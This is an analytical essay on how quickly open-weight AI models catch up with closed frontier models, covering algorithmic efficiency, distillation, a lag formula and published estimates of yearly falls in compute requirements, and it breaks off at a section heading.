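# The spread of algorithmic efficiency and how quickly open-weight AI models catch up

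## The catch-up argument and its terms

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies, many of them Chinese, publish such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models private and sell access to these closed models. The best open-weight models usually score below the best closed ones on tests of ability. Open-weight models reach the same scores some months later, but by then the closed models have often improved further.

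Many analysts expect that delay to stay short because of the catch-up argument. They say better training methods spread quickly through papers, staff moves and engineers rebuilding what a rival has shown to be possible, so a developer who comes second can reach a given ability for a fraction of what the first one paid. The argument drew wide attention in early 2025, after DeepSeek reported a training cost of only $5.6 million for a model that RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) placed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Whether the argument is right matters to governments because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses, nobody can fully recall weights once a developer has published them. The delay is therefore roughly the notice a government gets before a new capability is available to everyone.

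### Training compute and efficiency

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts well how a text continues. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

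More compute pays for more parameters or more training text, and predictions improve with both. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a curve from earlier experiments:

L = 1070 / C^0.155 + 1.7

Here C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss above 1.7 by about 30 percent.

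Loss is hard to relate to useful work. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gives a version in round numbers. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Now someone finds a method that needs half the compute. The 40 percent model costs $5 million and the 60 percent model $50 million, and the whole curve moves left:

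```
Share of tasks solved

60% |                                         N     O
    |
40% |                     N     O
    |
20% | N     O
    +-+-----+-------------+-----+-------------+-----+--
    $0.5M  $1M           $5M   $10M         $50M  $100M

O = old method   N = new method   (training cost, log scale)
```

With hardware prices fixed, spending is proportional to compute, so the factor of two between N and O at any given height is the new method's compute efficiency gain. A developer who still spends $10 million now gets about 46 percent, which would have cost $20 million before. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain.

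Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of training compute. One source is the mixture of experts, a network design that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (a word or a piece of one). Better data also raises efficiency, and Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of the measured gains, so "algorithmic" is a slightly misleading label.

Real models show the shift too. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch's estimate, roughly a sixth of the total for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, while GPT-4 scores 126.

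The sketch simplifies by drawing its two lines parallel, which means the new method saves the same factor at every compute budget. Some methods save a larger factor at larger budgets. Epoch's example is the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A follower with a small budget gains less from such a scale-dependent innovation than the leader does, even when both know the method.

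### Open weights, the frontier, lag and gap

Definitions of "open-weight" differ slightly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term for models released with complete weights, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) emphasizes users' freedom to download and modify the parameters. Neither definition requires the training data, and developers seldom supply it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Users can study the design of such a model but have to guess at much of how its developers prepared the data.

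The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, excluding models that companies keep for internal use. The leader is the developer that first reaches a capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later, usually with less compute. Followers need not publish their weights, and some change their policy on publishing them.

Two measures describe how far open-weight models are behind closed models. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in measured capability between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. People often confuse the two.

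*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, a score of 337 on an index that covers several years of models. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368, so the capability gap was 31 points. If Fable 5.2 had scored 400, the gap would have been 63 points. If Anthropic had released nothing after Fable 5.1 and no other company had passed it, the gap would have been close to zero. In both cases, the lag for the level of 337 would still have been 64 days.

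Some published figures use a running lag, which is the number of days since a closed model first reached the current best open-weight score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this lag had risen to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release.

On a chart of capability over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight lines, and the gap is the vertical distance. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points. Both depend on what is being tested. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months.

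The gap also depends on the unit of measurement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants a higher success rate. Success rates can't exceed 100 percent, so cheap and expensive models end up nearly equal for this engineer, however unequal their budgets. The other engineer wants the agent to finish ever longer tasks. Task length has no upper limit, and the expensive model can keep its advantage on this measure indefinitely. The lag is less sensitive to the choice of unit because it depends only on when each model reached a given level, which rescaling the measure doesn't change.

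### The four premises

The catch-up argument breaks down into four claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. The training compute needed for a fixed capability falls fast.
2. The methods behind the fall spread to followers.
3. Followers need not pay again for the research that produced those methods.
4. So the lag stays short.

Analysts can measure the fall in compute requirements by comparing the training compute of released models of similar capability from year to year. They can also train models with old and new methods side by side, which gives a cleaner comparison but has so far been possible only at small scale. Epoch interprets the existing estimates as a fall of several times a year, with very wide error bars.

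The evidence on whether methods spread is mostly historical. It includes who published what, who moved to which company, and how long rivals took to rebuild an advance. It also includes the training of DeepSeek-V3, where a follower came close to the leaders and then described how it did so. But copying may not narrow the gap, because leaders can also read followers' papers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold if both sides gain equally from the same method.

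The claim about research costs depends on the difference between the final training run, which produces the released model, and research compute, which goes into the experiments, failed runs and tests that come before it. Newspaper figures often blur the two. The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is largely about this difference. Amodei more or less accepts the figure as the cost of one model, but adds that the company's total spending on research and development was much higher. If followers have to repeat most of the leader's experiments, the cost of the final run is a poor guide to the cost of catching up. Company accounts are the best evidence on this.

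The three preceding claims imply a short lag only if followers' compute does not fall too far behind the leaders' and at least one follower publishes its weights. Training time also adds to the lag. In Epoch's example, a follower that learns a closed model's methods on the day of release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. Researchers can use the yearly fall in compute requirements to predict the lag in months, then check the prediction against measured lags.

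But a short measured lag would not show that the rest of the argument is right, because followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In the strict sense, the new model learns from the probabilities the older model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text, so followers mostly have to train on that, which is distillation in a looser sense. A follower that distills gets some of the leader's capability without learning the leader's methods. Evidence on training from rivals' outputs therefore bears on the claims about spread and about research costs, since distillation could substitute for both.

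### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two rates. Catch-up progress is how much the minimum training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. Frontier progress is the yearly gain that developers at the frontier get from better methods. In the sketch above, catch-up progress is the leftward shift at a height some model has already reached, and frontier progress is the extra height at the largest budget anyone has.

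Catch-up and frontier progress need separate numbers because the lines are not always parallel. Distillation, for example, produces catch-up progress but no frontier progress. A lab whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can distill it into a model of similar ability that needs much less compute, but, as Epoch notes, distillation does not let the lab reach higher capabilities with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Scale-dependent innovations favor frontier progress instead, because their largest gains come at the leader's level of compute.

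Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures it directly by picking a capability level and tracking how the least compute used to reach it so far falls over time. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what last year's methods could do with this year's compute. Labs rarely train such a model, so released models alone don't provide enough evidence, and researchers extrapolate from smaller experiments or rely on statistical assumptions.

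The catch-up argument depends on catch-up progress, because a follower is aiming at a capability level that already exists and wants to know when it will become affordable. Frontier progress affects how capable the leader will be by then, and so the size of the capability gap. Rapid frontier progress could even be bad for followers if the leader kept the methods secret or if they worked well only at very large scale.

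Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make a related distinction. As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can afford a higher level (the performance effect). Leaders benefit too, which Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect to help large investors keep their leads. Amodei, writing from inside a leading company, says that savings go straight into training smarter models, so total spending rises even as each level of ability gets cheaper.

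### The main positions

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) expect efficiency to keep followers close. They hold that rival labs always eventually work out and copy a leader's advance, and that this has taken about half as long with each new generation of models. Gundlach and colleagues go further and predict that models trained on small fixed budgets will approach the best ones, because extra compute improves models less and less. Their forecast is about the capability gap, and work on metrics by Fogelson and colleagues, which shares authors with theirs, limits it to measures that have a ceiling or grow extremely slowly.

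Epoch argues in its essay on compute-poor labs that compute determines who can compete at the frontier, and that better methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much of it. This conflicts with the catch-up argument less than it seems to, because a lab that never has enough compute to overtake the leader may still reach each of the leader's earlier capability levels a few months late.

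A third group credits distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running a model of given quality to the distillation of ever-better frontier models into smaller ones, and treats the usual estimates of training efficiency as misleading. Epoch also finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how a lab with little compute might keep up. If that is right, the lag depends partly on leading companies' decision to offer their best models widely. They can reverse that decision, and a model offered only to selected customers is much harder to distill.

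## Theory: from falling compute requirements to a lag in months

Estimates of catch-up progress are yearly rates. Converting them into a lag in months requires assumptions about how much compute the follower has, how fast the leader's and follower's budgets grow, and how soon the follower learns new methods.

### The access and performance effects

The standard model comes from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* whether firms with little data would catch up with data-rich firms once machine learning needed fewer examples. They wrote performance as a function f(d) of the quantity of data d and assumed that more data always helps, though eventually by less and less. A more efficient method shifts this curve to the left (the access effect) and upward (the performance effect).

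Pilz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to money spent on training compute. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on hardware prices. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on algorithmic efficiency. Putting the two together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the investment needed for a fixed p falls. One of their examples is training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

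They then imagine a large investor, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual, all waiting to reach "Capability X". Suppose their budgets are 100, 10 and 1, efficiency rises tenfold each period, and X requires 1,000 units of effective compute.

| Period | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 (gets X) | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 (gets X) | 100 |
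| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 (gets X) |

By period 3 everyone has X, but the large investor has a hundred times the effective compute that X requires and has probably found capabilities that nobody else can train. Its advantage over the secondary actor is tenfold in every row, which is why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread.

The table assumes that a new method multiplies everyone's resources by the same factor. Tucker and colleagues also consider methods that act like adding a fixed amount of data, for example when simulated data supplements real data. An addition helps small actors proportionally more. If budgets of 100 and 10 each gain 50, the ratio between them drops from 10 to 2.5. Most work on compute uses the multiplicative version, which is less favorable to followers. A good training dataset that anyone can download is arguably closer to an addition.

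### Exceptions to the basic model

Pilz and colleagues first assume that every budget stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. They then relax these assumptions and look at cases where the leader's advantage shrinks or stops mattering.

Performance ceilings help followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader in that field can barely improve while others keep getting closer. Diminishing returns have a similar but weaker effect. But a system's usefulness can keep rising even when its score is close to the ceiling. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system with 99 percent reliability completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, and one with 99.9 percent reliability completes 999. For anyone who needs long runs without errors, that 0.9-point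 gain makes the system about ten times as useful.

In some markets, a leader can keep most of the rewards with only a small performance advantage. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a company that builds its model into widely used office software makes it hard for customers to leave. These effects can raise the leader's profits, but they don't delay followers in reaching the same capability.

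Proprietary methods delay the spread of algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much such secrets matter, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. It estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

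These large advantages come mostly from small, efficient models. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The developer effect also includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers, not just secret algorithms. Even after Mertens and colleagues controlled for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so know-how is not a fixed property of a company. The results suggest that proprietary methods are an obstacle for followers, but that lack of compute is a larger one at the frontier.

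Finally, a developer with a large budget can publish a model's weights. Everyone else then gets the capability without training anything, so the access effect no longer matters for that model.

### A formula for the lag

The basic model predicts who gets a capability first, but not how many months later the others get it. A simple formula gives this lag. The formula is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that capability depends only on effective compute.

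Suppose the leader reaches some capability today with training compute C, and the follower has only C/R. Both budgets grow by a factor c each year, and better methods raise efficiency by a factor g each year. The follower learns each method d years after the leader. After t years, the follower's effective compute, measured against the leader's methods of today, is

(C/R) × c^t × g^(t − d)

The follower catches up with today's leader when this equals C. Calling that time L and taking logarithms gives

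L = (ln R + d ln g) / (ln g + ln c)

If the follower's budget is frozen, c equals 1 and the formula reduces to L = ln R / ln g + d.

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) and immediate access to every method (d = 0), the lags in months are:

| Yearly efficiency factor g | Follower's budget frozen | Both budgets grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 11 |
| 10 | 12 | 7.5 |
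| 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 60 | 7 | 5 |

The values of g span much of the published range. Several estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are near 3, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers ten or more possible, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives both 20 and 60. Fourfold compute growth is the low end of the four-to-fivefold range in Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* for pre-training, the main stage of training.

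Analysts' estimates of g differ by a factor of 20, but when budgets are growing, going from the lowest estimate to the highest shortens the lag only from 11 months to 5. The effect is this small because the formula contains the logarithm of g and because the follower's growing budget closes part of the gap. A follower with a fixed budget can catch up only through efficiency gains, so the same range of estimates changes its lag by a year and a half.

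If the follower learns methods after a delay, the lag grows by less than that delay. With g = 10, c = 4 and a delay of three months, the lag is about 9 months instead of 7.5, because the follower's compute keeps growing during the wait. If its compute were fixed, the delay would add the full three months.

Faster efficiency growth can shorten the follower's lag, but it does not reduce the leader's advantage on any given date. If both sides have the same methods, the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, whatever g is. If the follower's methods are d years old, the ratio is R × g^d, which grows with g. With a three-month delay and fourfold compute growth, raising g from 3 to 60 cuts the lag from about 12 months to 7 but increases the ratio of effective compute from 13 to 28.

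So a lag can be short even when the capability gap is large. Fogelson and colleagues cite a capability index, built from many benchmarks, that rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. On such an index, if the ratio of two developers' effective compute stays constant, the gap between their scores does too, and faster progress only makes both scores rise more quickly.

### Choosing the inputs

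The calculated lag depends heavily on whose compute is used for R. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total compute at ten times China's, equates this with a lead of one to two years, and says that most advances spread quickly. The formula gives a shorter lead. If compute grows fourfold a year and there is no delay in the spread of advances, a one-year lag would require efficiency to improve only 2.5-fold a year, and a two-year lag would require it to get worse.

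AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a fivefold American advantage in national compute, but its scenario through 2028 puts China only three to six months behind. Its reasoning is that the compute in a single project matters more than the national total. It forecasts that the leading American project will have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute and a centralized Chinese project will have 10 percent, which makes R between 1.5 and 2. With g = 3, c = 4 and a three-month delay, the formula gives a lag of three to five months. With R = 10 and the same other values, the lag would be 12 months.

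Analysts usually infer the rate of catch-up progress from later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The developers of those later models had already waited for the leader's methods to reach them, so the measured rate includes the delay d, and adding d separately can count it twice.

For example, suppose methods improve 20-fold a year and take three months to spread. A year after the leader, a follower can match the leader's model with 20^0.75, or about 9.5, times less compute, so someone comparing the two models would record g as 9.5. If the follower's budget is fixed at a tenth of the leader's, this value of g gives the correct lag of about 12 months when d is set to zero. Adding the three-month delay counts it twice and gives 15 months.

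If the cheaper model learned from the leader's outputs, the measured rate already includes the compute savings from distillation, so analysts shouldn't also lower R to account for them.

The formula has a further weakness: it lets methods improve at the same pace whatever the leader does. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that gets much of its progress from the leader. The follower's speed is a + δG, where a is the progress from its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

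T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Gan takes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments rather than measurements. In the constant-speed version of the model, these imply that u is about 3.9 and that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. The model also lets diffusion raise capability directly, without the follower needing compute to use what it has learned. Still, it seems right that a follower six months behind a moving leader may need much more than six months to catch up once the leader stops, if most of the follower's methods came from that leader.

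### If the leader's compute grows faster

Leaders have often raised their spending faster than everyone else, and Pilz and colleagues expected this to widen the leaders' performance lead for at least the near future. If R in the formula grows by a factor r each year, and c now stands for the follower's growth alone, the lag lengthens by ln r / (ln g + ln c) years each year. With g = 10 and c = 4, the lag grows by a little over two months a year if R doubles annually.

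A follower with a frozen budget falls further behind over time. If the leader's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, R rises from 10 to 40 in one year and, with g = 10, the lag grows from 12 months to 19. The frozen-budget column in the table above therefore applies only to a single capability level, and each later level takes longer to match.

The capability gap can eventually narrow even as the lag in months grows. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold a year for both, so effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the leader. The lag therefore grows by about 11 months every year. The difference in loss, however, peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years and falls below 0.1 by year ten,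 because each additional multiple of compute improves the leader's predictions by less.

The gap also closes on any other measure that has a ceiling. For measures without one, Fogelson and colleagues prove that, with reasonably smooth growth, the gap closes if and only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In the example, the logarithm of the leader's effective compute eventually becomes about 1.9 times the small developer's and stays there. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the gap in a measure that grows like log log C levels off instead of closing. The gap in a measure that rises with log C keeps widening.

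Even when convergence is certain, it may be slow. The gaps widen before they close, and a government could face many years in which only a few companies have a capability that, according to the theory, everyone will get.

R is also hard to predict because it may depend on the lead itself. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports simulations with two broad outcomes. In one, diffusion and similar forces erode an early lead. In the other, a modest lead compounds, for instance because the leader's economic gains pay for more infrastructure. Fogelson and colleagues raise the possibility that revenue stops justifying ever-larger training runs and the compute gap begins to shrink.

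### Does copying help compute-poor developers more?

In an April 2026 Epoch AI essay on compute-poor labs, Anson Ho points out that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides gain equally. He argues that a method narrows the gap only if it is asymmetric, meaning that it helps compute-poor labs much more than compute-rich ones.

This condition for competing at the frontier is stricter than necessary for the catch-up argument. A steady stream of methods that help everyone equally leaves R at 10 but still shortens the lag, because it raises g. A single such method shortens the lag only temporarily, because it helps the follower reach levels that the leader reached without it. Once both sides use it, the lag for new levels returns to its previous length.

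Compute-poor developers could in principle meet the condition by inventing better methods. They have talented researchers, and their shortage of compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas that save it. DeepSeek, for example, developed an attention mechanism called MLA and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. A leader might hesitate to try something similarly unproven on a run many times larger, because failure would cost proportionally more.

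Ho nevertheless thinks that developers with more compute probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale. Leading companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer also all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho concedes that some of these ideas may not have needed much compute to discover, which makes this last point weaker than the others.

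The AI Futures Project also doubts that talent can replace compute. In its forecast, a thousandfold increase in the pool of top-level researchers speeds up AI progress only 25-fold, because researchers still need compute to test their ideas. This result comes from a model of a future with automated research, so it is weak evidence at best about today's laboratories.

Copying looks more promising for followers, but leaders copy too, and open-weight models are especially easy for them to study. Researchers move from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer with much less compute, but also from universities to the largest companies. Ho cites an estimate from other industries that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Ho acknowledges that market value isn't compute efficiency, but spillovers of that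 size seem too small to cancel out a tenfold disadvantage.

Ho judges that distillation is the most asymmetric route and may narrow the gap by a factor of several, but probably not ten. Ho stresses that the evidence for this overall conclusion is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change it.

The best argument that copying shortens the lag is that it saves research compute, which the follower can use for the final training run instead. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 80 for research and 20 for the final run. A follower with 10 units that divides them the same way has 2 for its final run, so R is 10 and the lag, with g = 10 and c = 4, is 7.5 months. If copying lets the follower use only 2 of its 10 units for research, it has 8 for the final run, so R falls to 2.5 and the lag to about three months.

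The leader can't save in the same way, because nobody has yet run the experiments it needs. Copying can therefore help followers more than the leader, even if everyone eventually has every method. Ho accepts that avoiding research would help followers a lot, but finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Judging by those two companies, followers are closer to the 7.5-month case than to the three-month one.

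## Statistical estimates of how fast compute requirements fall

In the lag formula, g is the factor by which better methods cut compute requirements each year. Most published values of g are statistical estimates based on released models. Researchers record each model's release date, training compute and test scores, then estimate how much scores improved over time beyond what extra compute explains.

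### Two methods

The more direct method follows the cheapest models at a fixed level of capability. A researcher

1. picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index;
2. finds the first model that reached it;
3. keeps each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one;
4. plots the logarithm of compute against release date for these record-setting models and fits a straight line.

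If the fitted line drops by a factor of ten over a year, g is 10. The researcher then repeats this at other capability levels and averages the results.

Each line is usually fitted to only a few models, and two models released close together can make its slope implausibly steep. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, compute requirements would fall about 240 million-fold (5¹²) a year. More likely, xAI used much more compute than it needed.

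The other method fits one equation to all the models at once. In its simplest form:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b × years

Here k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln(compute), and b is the capability gained each year at fixed compute. A developer who only wanted to match last year's capability could reduce ln(compute) by b/k, so compute requirements fall by a factor of e^(b/k) a year.

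This method uses more of the data, but its accuracy depends on the equation. Developers also raised compute and improved their methods during the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate. An analyst who underestimates the contribution of compute (k) will overestimate g.

### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their equation treats model size and training data separately:

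L = A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. The factors q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data, and the equation assumes that both grow exponentially with the calendar year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of compute efficiency.

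Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. The one they preferred implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The range of 2× to 6× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* probably comes from this study. Epoch AI later used updated data and gave a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64×, which includes almost every rate proposed since.

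The study covers only pre-training, not the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. It also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. It measures only one innovation separately, the Transformer, which cut compute requirements by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

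Extending the trend over 2014–2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, but no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues warn that recent methods may do little for very small models, so the trend doesn't prove that a tiny model could now match a much larger one.

### Whitfill's objection

The equation assumes that every lab is equally efficient in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or either having better ones than a university. The differences between labs matter mainly because labs choose their compute and data budgets partly based on how good their methods are.

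The resulting bias could make the estimate of progress too low or too high. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to data, and the estimate is too low. If labs with good methods use less data because they can already beat their rivals, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated the problem with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods reduced the measured rate to 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93 percent. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed labs differ.

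Whitfill also makes a rough estimate of the bias. The exponent β, which measures the benefit of more data, is about 0.37 in training experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so using the experimental value would make the rate about nine times smaller. If this correction applied to the whole growth rate, 2.7× a year would become about 1.1×, and a follower with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute would need some 20 years to catch up.

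This correction is probably much too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two results could differ for many other reasons. One is that the experimental curve includes a floor below which loss can't fall, while the preferred equation in the 2024 study does not. Leaving out the floor flattens the fitted curve, which lowers β. It should also lower the coefficient on time, so the ratio between them need not change much, and Ho and colleagues report that including a floor makes no practical difference to their halving times. The general objection still holds, and it applies to nearly every estimate that relies on released models.

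### Estimates from many benchmarks

The 2024 study measured how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken the same tests, so they first had to build a common scale. They gave each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, then chose the values that best fit

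score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with a different scale.

To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared models that one developer had trained in different sizes with the same recipe. Differences in capability within such a family should come only from compute, so they used these differences to estimate k, which averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. They then used this k to calculate the part of each model's capability that compute did not explain. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, this part rose by 0.297 a year. Compute requirements therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year.

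They also looked at the models with the largest remainder at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. They estimated that compute requirements fell about 9× a year at this frontier of algorithmic quality, with a range of 3× to 40×. This figure is arguably more relevant to followers, who want the most efficient method available.

Both figures depend on only 12 LLaMA models. The first two families imply 5× and 4× a year at the capability frontier, but LLaMA 3.1 implies 20× because its larger models outperform its smaller ones by less. Ho and colleagues don't know why, and they are more suspicious of the 20× estimate.

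Other estimation methods give different answers from much the same data. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute instead of from families, the rate dropped to 2.7× at the capability frontier and 3.5× at the frontier of algorithmic quality. A simple regression on compute and time gave 20×. Fitting lines at fixed capability levels gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The two highest, 300× and 400×, came from overlapping capability bands, so they are hardly independent. Ho and colleagues consider line fitting quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

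### The 60× estimate

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which uses line fitting as its main method. The post combines Epoch's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks. The main analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 and excludes those with especially uncertain compute estimates.

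| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

The median is 16×. The headline figure of about 60× is a weighted geometric mean, with weights that Scher chose by judgment. Without the level of 45, where six models set records within seven months, that mean would be about 25×.

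As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction. At the 60× trend, a reduction of that size would take 7.1 months. However, the newer model relied on lengthy reasoning for its scores and wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index. Scher estimated that this made it roughly ten times as expensive to test. But the two base models, before the later training stages, were very close in capability, so extra reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The pair is still weak evidence for a general trend, since Scher picked the models partly because both were unusually efficient for their time.

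Scher's own estimate, after considering earlier research, is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

### Shah's objections

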